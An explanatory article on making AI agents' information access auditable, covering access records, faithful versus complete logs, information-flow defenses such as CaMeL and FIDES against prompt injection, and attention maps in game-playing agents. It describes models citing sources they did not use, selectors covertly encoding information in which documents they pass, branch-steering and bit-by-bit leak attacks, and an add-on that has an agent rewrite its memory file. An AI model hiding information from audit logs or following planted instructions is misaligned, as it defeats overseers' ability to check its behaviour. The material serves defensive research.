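# Can AI agents be built so that their access to information is auditable by design?

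## What an access record is and what it would have to show

An access record is a trace of the information that an AI system requested or read while it worked. Examples include a search query, the list of pages it returned, a log entry for an opened file, and a map of the input words that the network weighted most heavily. Auditors want these records so they can determine afterward what an answer or action was based on. Whether engineers can build a system whose records are reliable enough for this purpose is a harder question, and answering it requires distinguishing several ideas that people often group together as "sources."

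### The parts of an agent

Most of these systems contain a language model. The model takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds a token, and repeats. The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they store many facts, so a model can usually name the capital of Germany without looking it up. The context is the text the model is given at each step, including the user's question, any documents, and the earlier steps of the task.

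An agent is an AI system that acts in steps, choosing each action from what it has observed so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals with the help of tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The model itself only produces output, usually text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. When the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search or a file read, the harness executes it and puts the result into the model's context. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and how it receives observations. This matters for auditing because people write the harness and can make it keep a log.

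In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches passages before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, paired a retriever, which compares a question with 21 million Wikipedia passages and picks the closest few, with a generator, which writes the answer from the question and those passages. They considered it an advantage that people can inspect the knowledge such systems access. But the generator can also use information stored in its weights. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, its dependence on any particular passage faded after the first token, and Lewis and colleagues inferred that the generator could complete the title from its weights.

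Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, the result is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This push toward higher scores is called optimization pressure, and it applies whether or not it keeps the access record informative.

### Why people want the record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have, and the company has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Ordinary errors create the same need. In an example from *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it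 after the price has gone stale, so the run fails although every step ran in order. A record may also expose misuse, for instance by showing that a planted passage steered the output. For these purposes, an access record has to show which information went in and which of it mattered, but not how the network turned that information into an output. Explaining that computation is the larger aim of interpretability research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic, which long worked toward fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, has shifted substantially toward research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

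### Access, use and report

Access is what the agent could have drawn on. In the narrow sense, this is the text in its context; in a wider sense, it includes every file and page its tools could have opened. Use is what influenced the output. Report is what the agent cites as its sources. A harness can log that it delivered a document, which establishes access in the narrow sense, and a reader can see a citation, which is a report, but neither shows whether the document influenced the output.

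Use needs an experiment, or at least the thought of one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start from the idea that if a part of the context led to a response, removing that part should substantially affect the response. Take a context C, a question Q and the response R that the model gave. The model assigns that response a probability p(R | C, Q). Now delete one source s from the context and compute the probability again. The drop

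log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

indicates how much the response depended on s. If the model misread the source and wrote something false, the drop can still be large, because the source caused the mistake. If the model answered from its weights, the drop should be close to zero for every source.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution and contrast it with corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the same corroborating sources would still apply if another model produced the same output. Finding that a cited page supports a sentence is therefore useful for assessing the sentence, but it tells a reader very little about whether the model used the page.

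### Complete records and faithful records

An access record is complete if it includes everything from the outside world that could have influenced the agent, and faithful if the items it lists are the ones that caused the agent's behavior. A record can easily be one without being the other. A log of every file an agent opened may be complete but not faithful, if most of the files made no difference. A list of exactly the two files that mattered is faithful, but it won't help an auditor who needs to rule out the influence of a third.

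A single flat list can be complete and contain no unused entries only if the agent used everything that could have influenced it. This is part of the appeal of a bottleneck, a narrow part of a system that all information must pass through to affect the output. If very little gets through, the complete list is short and has less room for unused entries.

Neither definition covers information stored in the model's weights. The model learned that information in training, before the record began, so a faithful record is empty when an answer rests on it alone. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that a model answering from its weights should cite itself or nothing.

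The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining what models do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. One example is an invented system that highlights words in its input to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the outputs with nicer-looking explanations, but every explanation would be false. In a more serious example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst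 outcome in that case.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations carry over to access records. The first is that people shouldn't grade an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because they can judge only whether it is plausible. If they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. The second is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness will probably never be achieved, so they ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

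### Where a record can arise, and what "by design" means

An access record can come from inside the network, from the boundary where data enters, or from the model's own statements. The usual example from inside the network is an attention map, a table of how heavily the network weights each part of its input while computing the next step. Records at the boundary include retrieval queries, lists of fetched passages and logs of tool calls. Records in the model's own statements include citations and written accounts of its reasoning.

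These places differ in who or what produces the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links in a record by origin. Instrumented links come from the harness. Inferred links come from someone who works them out later, for example by rerunning the agent with a piece missing. Declared links are the agent's self-reports, which the paper ranks as the weakest because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. An attention map doesn't fit neatly into one category, because software reads the numbers off mechanically, but concluding that a word mattered because its number is large is an inference.

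A property holds by design when the system's structure guarantees it, regardless of what the model has learned or been instructed to do. For example, if files can reach the model only through the harness, the harness logs each file before returning its contents, and the agent can't edit the harness or the log, then every file that reaches the model is logged. Training can't change this, because it adjusts only the model's weights. By contrast, a model trained to cite its sources may do so very reliably, but this is learned behavior, which further training or an unusual input could change.

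A record built into a system can still leave out too much. Nian and colleagues describe a log which shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. They class such an action as covered but not recoverable. They also prove that if a rule depends on some field, such as whether a person approved the action, and no relevant entry contains that field, then nobody can decide from the record whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log holds. A built-in record can also be misleading. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design, since the documents are retrieved too late to have influenced the answer.

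The guarantee in the file example covers only access. In Zhao's dependency graphs of agent runs, a link that comes directly from the log records shared access to a resource but doesn't prove reliance. Wiring could in principle guarantee more if it forced everything that affects the output through a channel narrow enough to read. Whether any such channel stays readable is an empirical question. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other, and shouldn't be accepted on the designer's word. The same surely applies to "auditable by design".

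### One answer, five documents

A customer asks a travel agency's assistant whether trains run from Oslo to Bergen on 2 May and how long the trip takes. The harness puts five documents into the context. The assistant replies that trains run that day, that the trip takes about seven hours, and that the morning departure is the better choice. It cites documents 1 and 2. The last column of the table is stipulated for this example; in a real case, nobody can observe that information directly.

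| Document | Cited? | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The railway's service notice for May | Yes | Led to the statement that trains run |
| 2. An encyclopedia article on the line | Yes | None: the seven hours came from the weights |
| 3. A forum post praising the morning train | No | Led to the recommendation |
| 4. Another customer's booking | No | None |
| 5. A restaurant guide to Bergen | No | None |

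If Document 1 is listed and was used, an auditor who has only the citations would be right to conclude that it shaped the answer. But the citation doesn't show that the notice supports the answer. The notice may have announced replacement buses, for example, and the model may have misread it. Listing the notice would still be faithful in the sense used here, because it caused the sentence. Wallat and colleagues would not call the citation faithful, because their definition requires support as well as causal influence.

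Document 2 is listed but unused. The model already had the figure and attached a source that agreed with it, which is post-rationalization. The auditor would conclude that the seven hours came from the encyclopedia and that correcting the article would correct the assistant. If the journey time changes, the agency could update the article and keep giving out the old figure. The citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the article.

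The most dangerous mistake comes from Document 3, which the model used but did not list. The auditor would attribute the recommendation to the model's general knowledge and never look at the forum. If someone with an interest in the morning train planted the post, the auditor could not tell from the citations.

Documents 4 and 5 are neither listed nor used. Omitting the restaurant guide hardly matters, but omitting the booking would lead the auditor to conclude that the assistant never received another customer's details. The harness did deliver them, and that delivery may break the agency's privacy rules whatever the answer contained. The harness's own log would correct this error by showing all five documents, but it could also lead the auditor to the opposite error of concluding that the booking influenced the answer. The log is a complete record of what entered the context, but three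 of the five documents in it were not used.

Deleting documents one at a time and rerunning the question would resolve much of this, but it can mislead when two documents contain the same information. If the restaurant guide were replaced with a news report that repeats the railway's notice, the model could give the same answer after either document was deleted, so each would look unused until both were removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete many random combinations of sources, which can reveal such pairs. Wallat and colleagues allow for the problem in one of their conditions for a faithful citation. When the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the old one by another route, through other evidence or its own memory. An auditor who sees only the output can detect a different statement but not a different route.

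## What can be proved about an agent that reads only through a recorded channel

Suppose an agent can learn about the outside world only through its harness, and the harness records everything it passes to the agent. Then nothing in the outside world can influence the agent's actions without first affecting the record. The proof is a few lines long and holds for any model, regardless of what its training rewarded. Building a system that meets these conditions is harder, and the result is easy to overinterpret.

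### The basic guarantee

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(X;A) is the mutual information between X and A in bits, and it is zero exactly when X and A are statistically independent. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(X;A|W) is the same quantity for someone who already knows W.

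Let X be the state of the outside world, R the record, A the agent's action and W the model's weights. The central assumption is that X affects A only through R. Someone who knows the record and the weights then can't predict the action any better by also looking at the world, so I(X;A|R,W) = 0. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which gives two ways to split up what R and A together reveal about X:

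I(X;R,A|W) = I(X;R|W) + I(X;A|R,W)

I(X;R,A|W) = I(X;A|W) + I(X;R|A,W)

The assumption makes I(X;A|R,W) zero, and I(X;R|A,W) can't be negative. Setting the two right-hand sides equal therefore gives

I(X;A|W) ≤ I(X;R|W)

This is the data processing inequality with the weights held fixed. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states the general version for use with learning agents. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) says more plainly that transforming measured data further can't produce new information about the thing measured.

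For example, if a lending agent sees only a recorded yes or no to "has this applicant missed a payment?", its decision can carry at most one bit about the applicant's file, however large the model is. When the record contains whole documents, the bound may be millions of bits, which is too loose to be of much use. The bound is useful when it is zero. The same argument works if X is only a part of the world, such as one salary file. If the record is independent of that file, so is the action. The record may depend on the file even if the agent never opened it, because a recorded email might mention the salary.

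The argument still holds when an agent chooses later searches after reading earlier results, as most agents do, provided R is the full transcript. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to algorithms that query a dataset repeatedly. Each step may depend in any way on the transcript so far, but if a later step queries the data again, that query's result must be added to the transcript before the inequality applies.

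The full list of assumptions is short but demanding:

- The record holds everything the agent received, which means contents and not just file names. It also includes error messages and, if the agent can see a clock, the time each call took.
- The stored copy matches what the agent received.
- The weights stay fixed during the run.
- The random draws in the model's sampling don't depend on the world except through the record.

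### Where the guarantee becomes empty or misleading

**Stored memory.** Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behavior in later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a web page on Monday and writes a note in such a file, and on Friday the harness loads the file without logging it. Friday's action can then depend on the web page even though nothing in Friday's record depends on it. A valid bound must therefore include the memory M: I(X;A|W) ≤ I(X;R,M|W). Logging the file's contents each time the harness loads it would restore the guarantee, but the auditor would still need Monday's log to find out where the note came from.

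**Facts in the weights.** In the earlier train example, the assistant could have given the seven-hour travel time with an empty record. Both sides of the inequality would then be zero, which is correct and tells the auditor almost nothing. Zero bits means that, given those weights, the answer didn't respond to the current state of the world. It doesn't mean the answer contained no facts. Without holding the weights fixed, the bound becomes

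I(X;A) ≤ I(X;W) + I(X;R|W)

and nobody has a readable inventory of what I(X;W) covers. The guarantee is therefore worth most for information the model can't have met in training, such as today's price or a private booking. If a developer later trains the model on its own transcripts, some of that information can move into the weights too.

**A selector that has seen everything.** Suppose a separate component reads 1,000 documents and passes five to the agent, and the harness records those five. The inequality holds, because the record shows which five arrived. But an auditor who reads the five texts will probably assume that the agent learned only what they say. There are

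(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 = 8,250,291,250,200

ways to choose five documents from 1,000, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 42.9. The choice alone can carry up to 42.9 bits before the agent reads a word, enough to spell out any 12-digit number. If the order of the documents also reaches the agent, the 120 possible orders add another 6.9 bits.

These are maximums, and a selector that always picks the same five documents conveys nothing by its choice. But a code can carry very little information and still be harmful. For example, a selector could answer a yes-or-no question by passing only even-numbered documents when the answer is yes, and training for accuracy can reward it for doing so.

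Ordinary retrieval has the same structure. Lewis and colleagues' retriever searches 21 million passages, and a choice of five of them can carry up to about 115 bits. If a retriever ranks passages by similarity to the question, its choices probably carry far less hidden information. An auditor who has kept a copy of the retriever and the collection can also recompute the choices, but this only confirms that the retriever made them.

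The problem does not arise when the choice depends only on material already in the record. Suppose the harness gives the agent a recorded list of 1,000 titles, and the agent picks five documents to open. It can still pick any of the eight trillion sets, but its choice depends only on the titles, its weights and chance, so the choice reveals nothing new about the unopened documents. The agent gets new information only when the harness delivers the five texts, which are also in the record. If an agent writes its own search queries, the queries depend only on recorded material, but the search engine's ranking of the results does not.

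### Noninterference and the labeling of data

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is an older, all-or-nothing version of this guarantee from computer security. It requires that changing a system's secret inputs never changes what someone with only public access can observe. Language models sample their outputs, so for them changing the secrets must not change the probabilities of the public outputs. The public outputs then carry zero bits about the secrets. The same definition can be applied to trust, where it requires that untrusted inputs never affect trusted outputs.

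Engineers usually enforce such properties with information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label stating who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything computed from several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read text derived from both. A label that names sources is in effect a small access record, since it lists what could have influenced the labeled value.

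The main reason to use this technique in agents is to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the agent follows it as an instruction. Labels alone would stop many such attacks, but once an agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted from then on. The harness would then have to block most of what the agent does next. Two designs from 2025 avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

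#### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, which builds on the dual-LLM pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. Another model reads untrusted text and extracts values, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter checks these tags against a security policy before each tool call.

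The design is meant to guarantee that planted text can't rewrite the plan. It can change only the value of a variable, and the policy limits where that value may go. This assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written correct policies.

Untrusted data can still affect which part of a fixed plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and describes an attack called "branch steering". In this attack, a malicious page returns data that leads the program to take the branch the attacker wants.

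CaMeL also lacks a proof comparable to a noninterference theorem. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks that such a proof would have exposed. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's account balance is low. The interpreter raises a variable's label only in branches that run. When the balance is high, the branch that changes "rich" doesn't run, so the variable stays marked as public and a later step can email its value to an attacker. This is a problem for access records generally, because the attacker learns about the balance from a change that did not run.

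Another leak comes from code outside the interpreter. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop tries again, and whether the policy blocked it can depend on a secret. Each attempt may leak only one bit, but the loop can repeat, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

#### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, whose planning model picks one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread. It can also read the variable's contents, but this makes the context untrusted and limits later actions.

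A middle option is to let the planner read only a yes-or-no answer about the data. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks an isolated model whether any of the emails requests one. If the answer is yes, it has the isolated model extract the details into a new variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can trigger a false meeting or change its details, but can't make the planner read instructions.

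FIDES enforces two main policies. It allows a consequential action only if the decision came from a trusted context, and it sends data only to people allowed to read it. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues can prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers data that the system copies or transforms and passes along, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent chose to call. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing. It also depends on correct labels, and in practice someone has to guess many of them, for instance by assuming that only an email's sender and recipients may read it.

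### What the guarantees cost in completed tasks

Both systems have been influential partly because of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it using GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

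| Task suite | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks on average across the four suites, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the completions lost under plain labeling, except in the travel suite, where the policies allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. The reasoning model o1 did better, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

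Estimates of CaMeL's task performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as comparable to an undefended agent's, but later reruns found a large drop. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With policy checks off, it completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5, but turning the checks on reduced this to 37.5% with either model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks with the small model GPT-4o-mini, less than half the undefended agent's rate. All three works present competing systems and had to fit CaMeL into their own test setups, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but it would be surprising if the drop were an artifact in all three.

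The usual comparison is also somewhat unfair to these designs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the protected agent must finish its tasks without human approval, while the unprotected agent takes actions that a careful company would ask a person to approve. Several of them had worked on FIDES, and their successor to it, PRUDENTIA, tells the planner about labels and policies so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten chores, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

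Other successors from 2026 also try to complete tasks that earlier systems could not. *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue when a policy blocks an action, where earlier systems abort. On its own test workflows, it completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds the checks into a typed programming language and lets a model that has read untrusted data call the tools its labels permit. *SPA* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that persist across queries, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents.

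The strongest proof so far comes from Garby and colleagues, who designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs the model writes at run time. The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem, which also covers the interpreter that calls the model. The theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that is public. It assumes that all data sources are inside the program, so it doesn't cover real external tools.

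The agent completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. The language lets it mark untrusted data as trusted only through an explicit command called "endorse". Without the command, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Both successful attacks went through an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. For an auditor, an explicit endorsement is arguably still better than a silent exception, because the program text shows where the guarantee stops.

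An attack score near zero is only weak evidence that the labels work. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking attack pairs needed a tool or file that the user's task would never put in the plan, so an agent that plans before it reads will generally defeat them without labels. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks off.

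### What a log must contain before anyone can check a rule

The data processing inequality also limits auditors: if an auditor sees a run only through its log, the verdict can't contain more information about the run than the log does. Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents* by Nian and colleagues, the earlier result about missing fields, gives a concrete case of this limit for machine-checkable rules.

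If a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the outcome is undecidable, rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof combines the fields recovered from all the relevant steps. Deciding the rule requires every field on its list, and the combined set lacks one, so the check fails.

For example, a company may forbid its agent from contacting outside servers after reading customer data unless it has first removed the names. Suppose the log lists every file read and every network call but doesn't record the kind of data in each file. The auditor then can't tell which network calls followed a read of customer data. Nian and colleagues say that this isn't a deep result and follows mostly from the definition of decidability. In practice, it means the designer has to choose the log's fields before the run, because no later analysis can recover information that left no trace. Similarly,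 signing a log after the run can't show that nobody altered it before it was signed.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A log can have every required field and still contain false values.

### What could have influenced the agent, and what did

A record can stay complete but become less informative as labels spread. Once an agent has touched sensitive data, everything it produces afterward inherits the label, a problem security researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents, without running any language models. Groups with more direct links between agents tended to have a smaller share of tool calls marked sensitive (correlation −0.96), because fewer messages passed through intermediaries that then picked up the label. But even the ideal arrangement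 for each task couldn't prevent the spread. In a long enough run, a label may list most of what the agent has seen, including a great deal that didn't affect its output.

Costa and colleagues mention a way to shorten the list, which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method finds the part of the context that seems to matter, discards the rest and generates the response again from that part alone. The shorter label then describes the model's input for the final response. However, the step that chose this part used the full context, so it is again a selector whose choice can carry information.

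None of these guarantees requires the agent to use what it reads. An agent that ignores every document in its log still satisfies the inequality. The guarantees also don't cover the quality of a decision. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. GPT-4o changed it because one amount was large, without opening the untrusted description of the payment. This broke no policy, and the labels correctly showed that the description had not influenced the decision. They couldn't show which of the trusted amounts and dates had mattered. Finding that out would require rerunning the test with one of them changed.

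## Attention as a record of what a model looked at

Attention lets a neural network draw on many parts of its input at once, giving each part a numerical weight. Software can read those weights at every step and draw them over a game screen or a page of text. The result is called an attention map, and it appears to show what the network was looking at. A harness log shows which documents reached a model, and an accurate attention map would also show which parts of those documents the model used.

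Most networks mix the parts of their input together before they compute the attention weights, so a large weight on one part may bring in information from another.

### Queries, keys and values

The network turns each part of the input into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The key serves to match the part against a request, and the value holds the content that the part can pass on. A third vector, the query, represents the request. To score a part, the network multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

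weight of part i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all parts j

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, three parts with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 10, they contribute 0.67, 0.24 and 0.90 to the output, so the part with the smallest weight contributes the most. An attention map shows the weights but not the values. Softmax also never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every part has at least a small effect. Hard attention avoids this by picking some parts and discarding the rest.

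### An Atari agent that sees the screen through attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made attention the bottleneck of an agent that plays Atari games. At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. A vision network slides small filters over the 210-by-160-pixel frame and reduces it to a grid of 27 by 20 cells. A recurrent layer, which carries memory from step to step, then updates each cell.
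2. The agent splits the numbers in each cell into a key and a value, and appends a fixed code for the cell's position to both.
3. A second recurrent network, the one that chooses actions, produces four queries from its state at the previous step. The queries therefore don't depend directly on the current frame.
4. The agent compares each query with all 540 keys, and a softmax over the grid turns the scores into an attention map.
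5. For each query, the agent adds up the values, weighted by the map, to get one answer vector.
6. The action network receives the four answers and the four queries, updates its state and picks an action.

The sum in step 5 is the bottleneck. It reduces about 69,000 numbers in the grid to 736 in the four answers and loses the layout of the screen, except for what the position codes preserve.

Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalized scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Across 57 games, the attention agent had a median of 407.1%. A baseline without attention or memory reached 284.5%, and one with memory but no attention reached 45.0%. The baseline with memory scored close to zero on many games, so it is a weak comparison. The attention agent failed at some games that the simpler baseline played well, such as Chopper Command (12.3% against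 5,885.2%). Still, the bottleneck didn't lower scores overall, whereas the information-flow checks made language-model agents complete many fewer tasks.

#### Tests of the maps

Mott and colleagues tested whether the attended objects influenced the agent's actions or were only correlated with them. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish, they drew an extra fish into the image at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

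This intervention test shows that a new object can change both the map and the actions. But Mott and colleagues show only one episode and give no success rate, and any competent Seaquest agent might shoot at a new fish. A harder test would alter something the map leaves dark and check that the actions stay the same.

Two other experiments come closer to that. In the first, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, and performance on four games held up. In the second, they blurred one small spot of a frame at a time and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the sensitive spots matched the attention maps well. One query's map matched the spots that affected the agent's choice of action, and another's matched those that affected its estimate of future reward.

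Mott and colleagues also tested whether the queries need to come from the action network. On seven games, the full agent had a median score of 541.1%. The median fell to 274.7% with fixed queries and to 274.5% with no queries. Scores fell in six of the games but rose in Seaquest, perhaps because its enemies follow a fixed pattern. The experiment measures performance, not the accuracy of the maps, but it matters for auditing because a query is also a record. The researchers could split each query into a part that responds to content and a part that responds to position. In the racing game Enduro, one query mostly used content to track the player's car and the score, while another attended to a location just ahead of the car.

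Some bright spots on the attention map covered empty parts of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent watched points on both sides of its ship and dodged as soon as a bullet crossed one. The useful information at these points was usually the absence of a bullet, and an auditor who read the map as a list of objects would miss it.

#### What happens before attention acts

A bright cell on the grid can contain information from outside the matching patch of screen. Judging by the filter sizes, each cell takes in a square of at least 20 by 20 pixels, and the squares overlap because neighboring cells are only 8 pixels apart. The recurrent layer also lets each cell draw on its neighbors' memory, so information can move one cell per step and could cross all 27 rows in 26 steps, which is less than two seconds of play. A bright cell over empty water could therefore encode where an enemy was a second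 earlier.

Mott and colleagues don't measure how much of this the trained agent does, and their tests would mostly miss it. Zeroing the small weights removes cells without changing any pixels. The blur test changes pixels, but only in the latest frame, so it doesn't affect older information in memory. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

The agent's previous action and reward also reach the action network without passing through attention, but a designer could easily log them. The action network's memory is harder to deal with, because an action may depend on something the agent attended to much earlier. A complete record for one action therefore has to include all the attention maps since the start of the episode.

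Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, tried to fix the problem of overlapping squares. They point out that stretching a small grid back over the screen displaces the highlights from the objects, and that one object can light up several cells. For example, in Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders maps, the highlights on the enemies are too far to the upper left for one query and too far to the lower left for another. Pham and Cangelosi's agent first divides the image with windows that don't overlap, which eliminates the displacement, and computes a single attention map from the result. It applies ordinary overlapping filters only after that, and includes them because they help it learn.

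The new maps line up much better with the objects, and the agent scores about as well as a conventional one. But Pham and Cangelosi judge the maps by eye and say no standard measure of interpretability exists. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies here, since people looking at a map can judge only whether it is plausible. The agent also takes four consecutive frames as one input, so a highlighted location still covers a short stretch of time.

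### Ten patches out of 529

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) used hard selection instead. The agent cuts a 96-by-96-pixel image into 529 overlapping patches and computes a query and a key for each one. Each patch divides a total attention weight of one among all the patches, and the agent selects the ten that receive the most. A small recurrent controller then chooses the action. Ordinary gradient training can't handle the abrupt selection of the top ten, so an evolutionary algorithm tuned all 3,667 parameters. The agent solved both of its tasks, a top-down car race and a Doom level where the player dodges fireballs.

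The controller receives only the coordinates of the ten winning patches' centers, 20 numbers per frame, and the agent discards the patches' contents. If the map highlights a fireball, the controller receives its position but nothing that identifies it as a fireball. The controller can still act sensibly because evolution shaped it and the selector together, so the selector keeps picking the kind of thing the controller evolved to respond to.

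The 20 coordinates are a complete record of what the controller receives from each frame. However, the selector computes its choice from all 529 patches, and its ordered choice of ten patches can carry up to about 90 bits of information per frame.

One of Tang and colleagues' failure cases suggests that this matters in practice. They replaced the grass background of the race with random noise and trained new agents from scratch. These agents selected only noise patches, never the road, yet they averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty, where 900 counts as solving the task. A controller that receives only coordinates could hardly have followed randomly generated tracks that well unless the positions of the noise patches revealed where the road was. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy, but someone reading the map literally would conclude that the agent ignored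 the road.

The map was a better guide to what the original agent didn't need. Tang and colleagues changed parts of the racing scene that don't affect the task, then reran the trained agents without retraining them. The comparison agents are a "world model" agent that learns to compress the whole image, a similar network trained by a genetic algorithm, and one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows average scores over 100 races.

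| Agent | Original | Changed colors | Black side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

Tang and colleagues admit that these changes favor agents like theirs and do not alter the objects the agent attends to. When they added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake one.

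#### Successors

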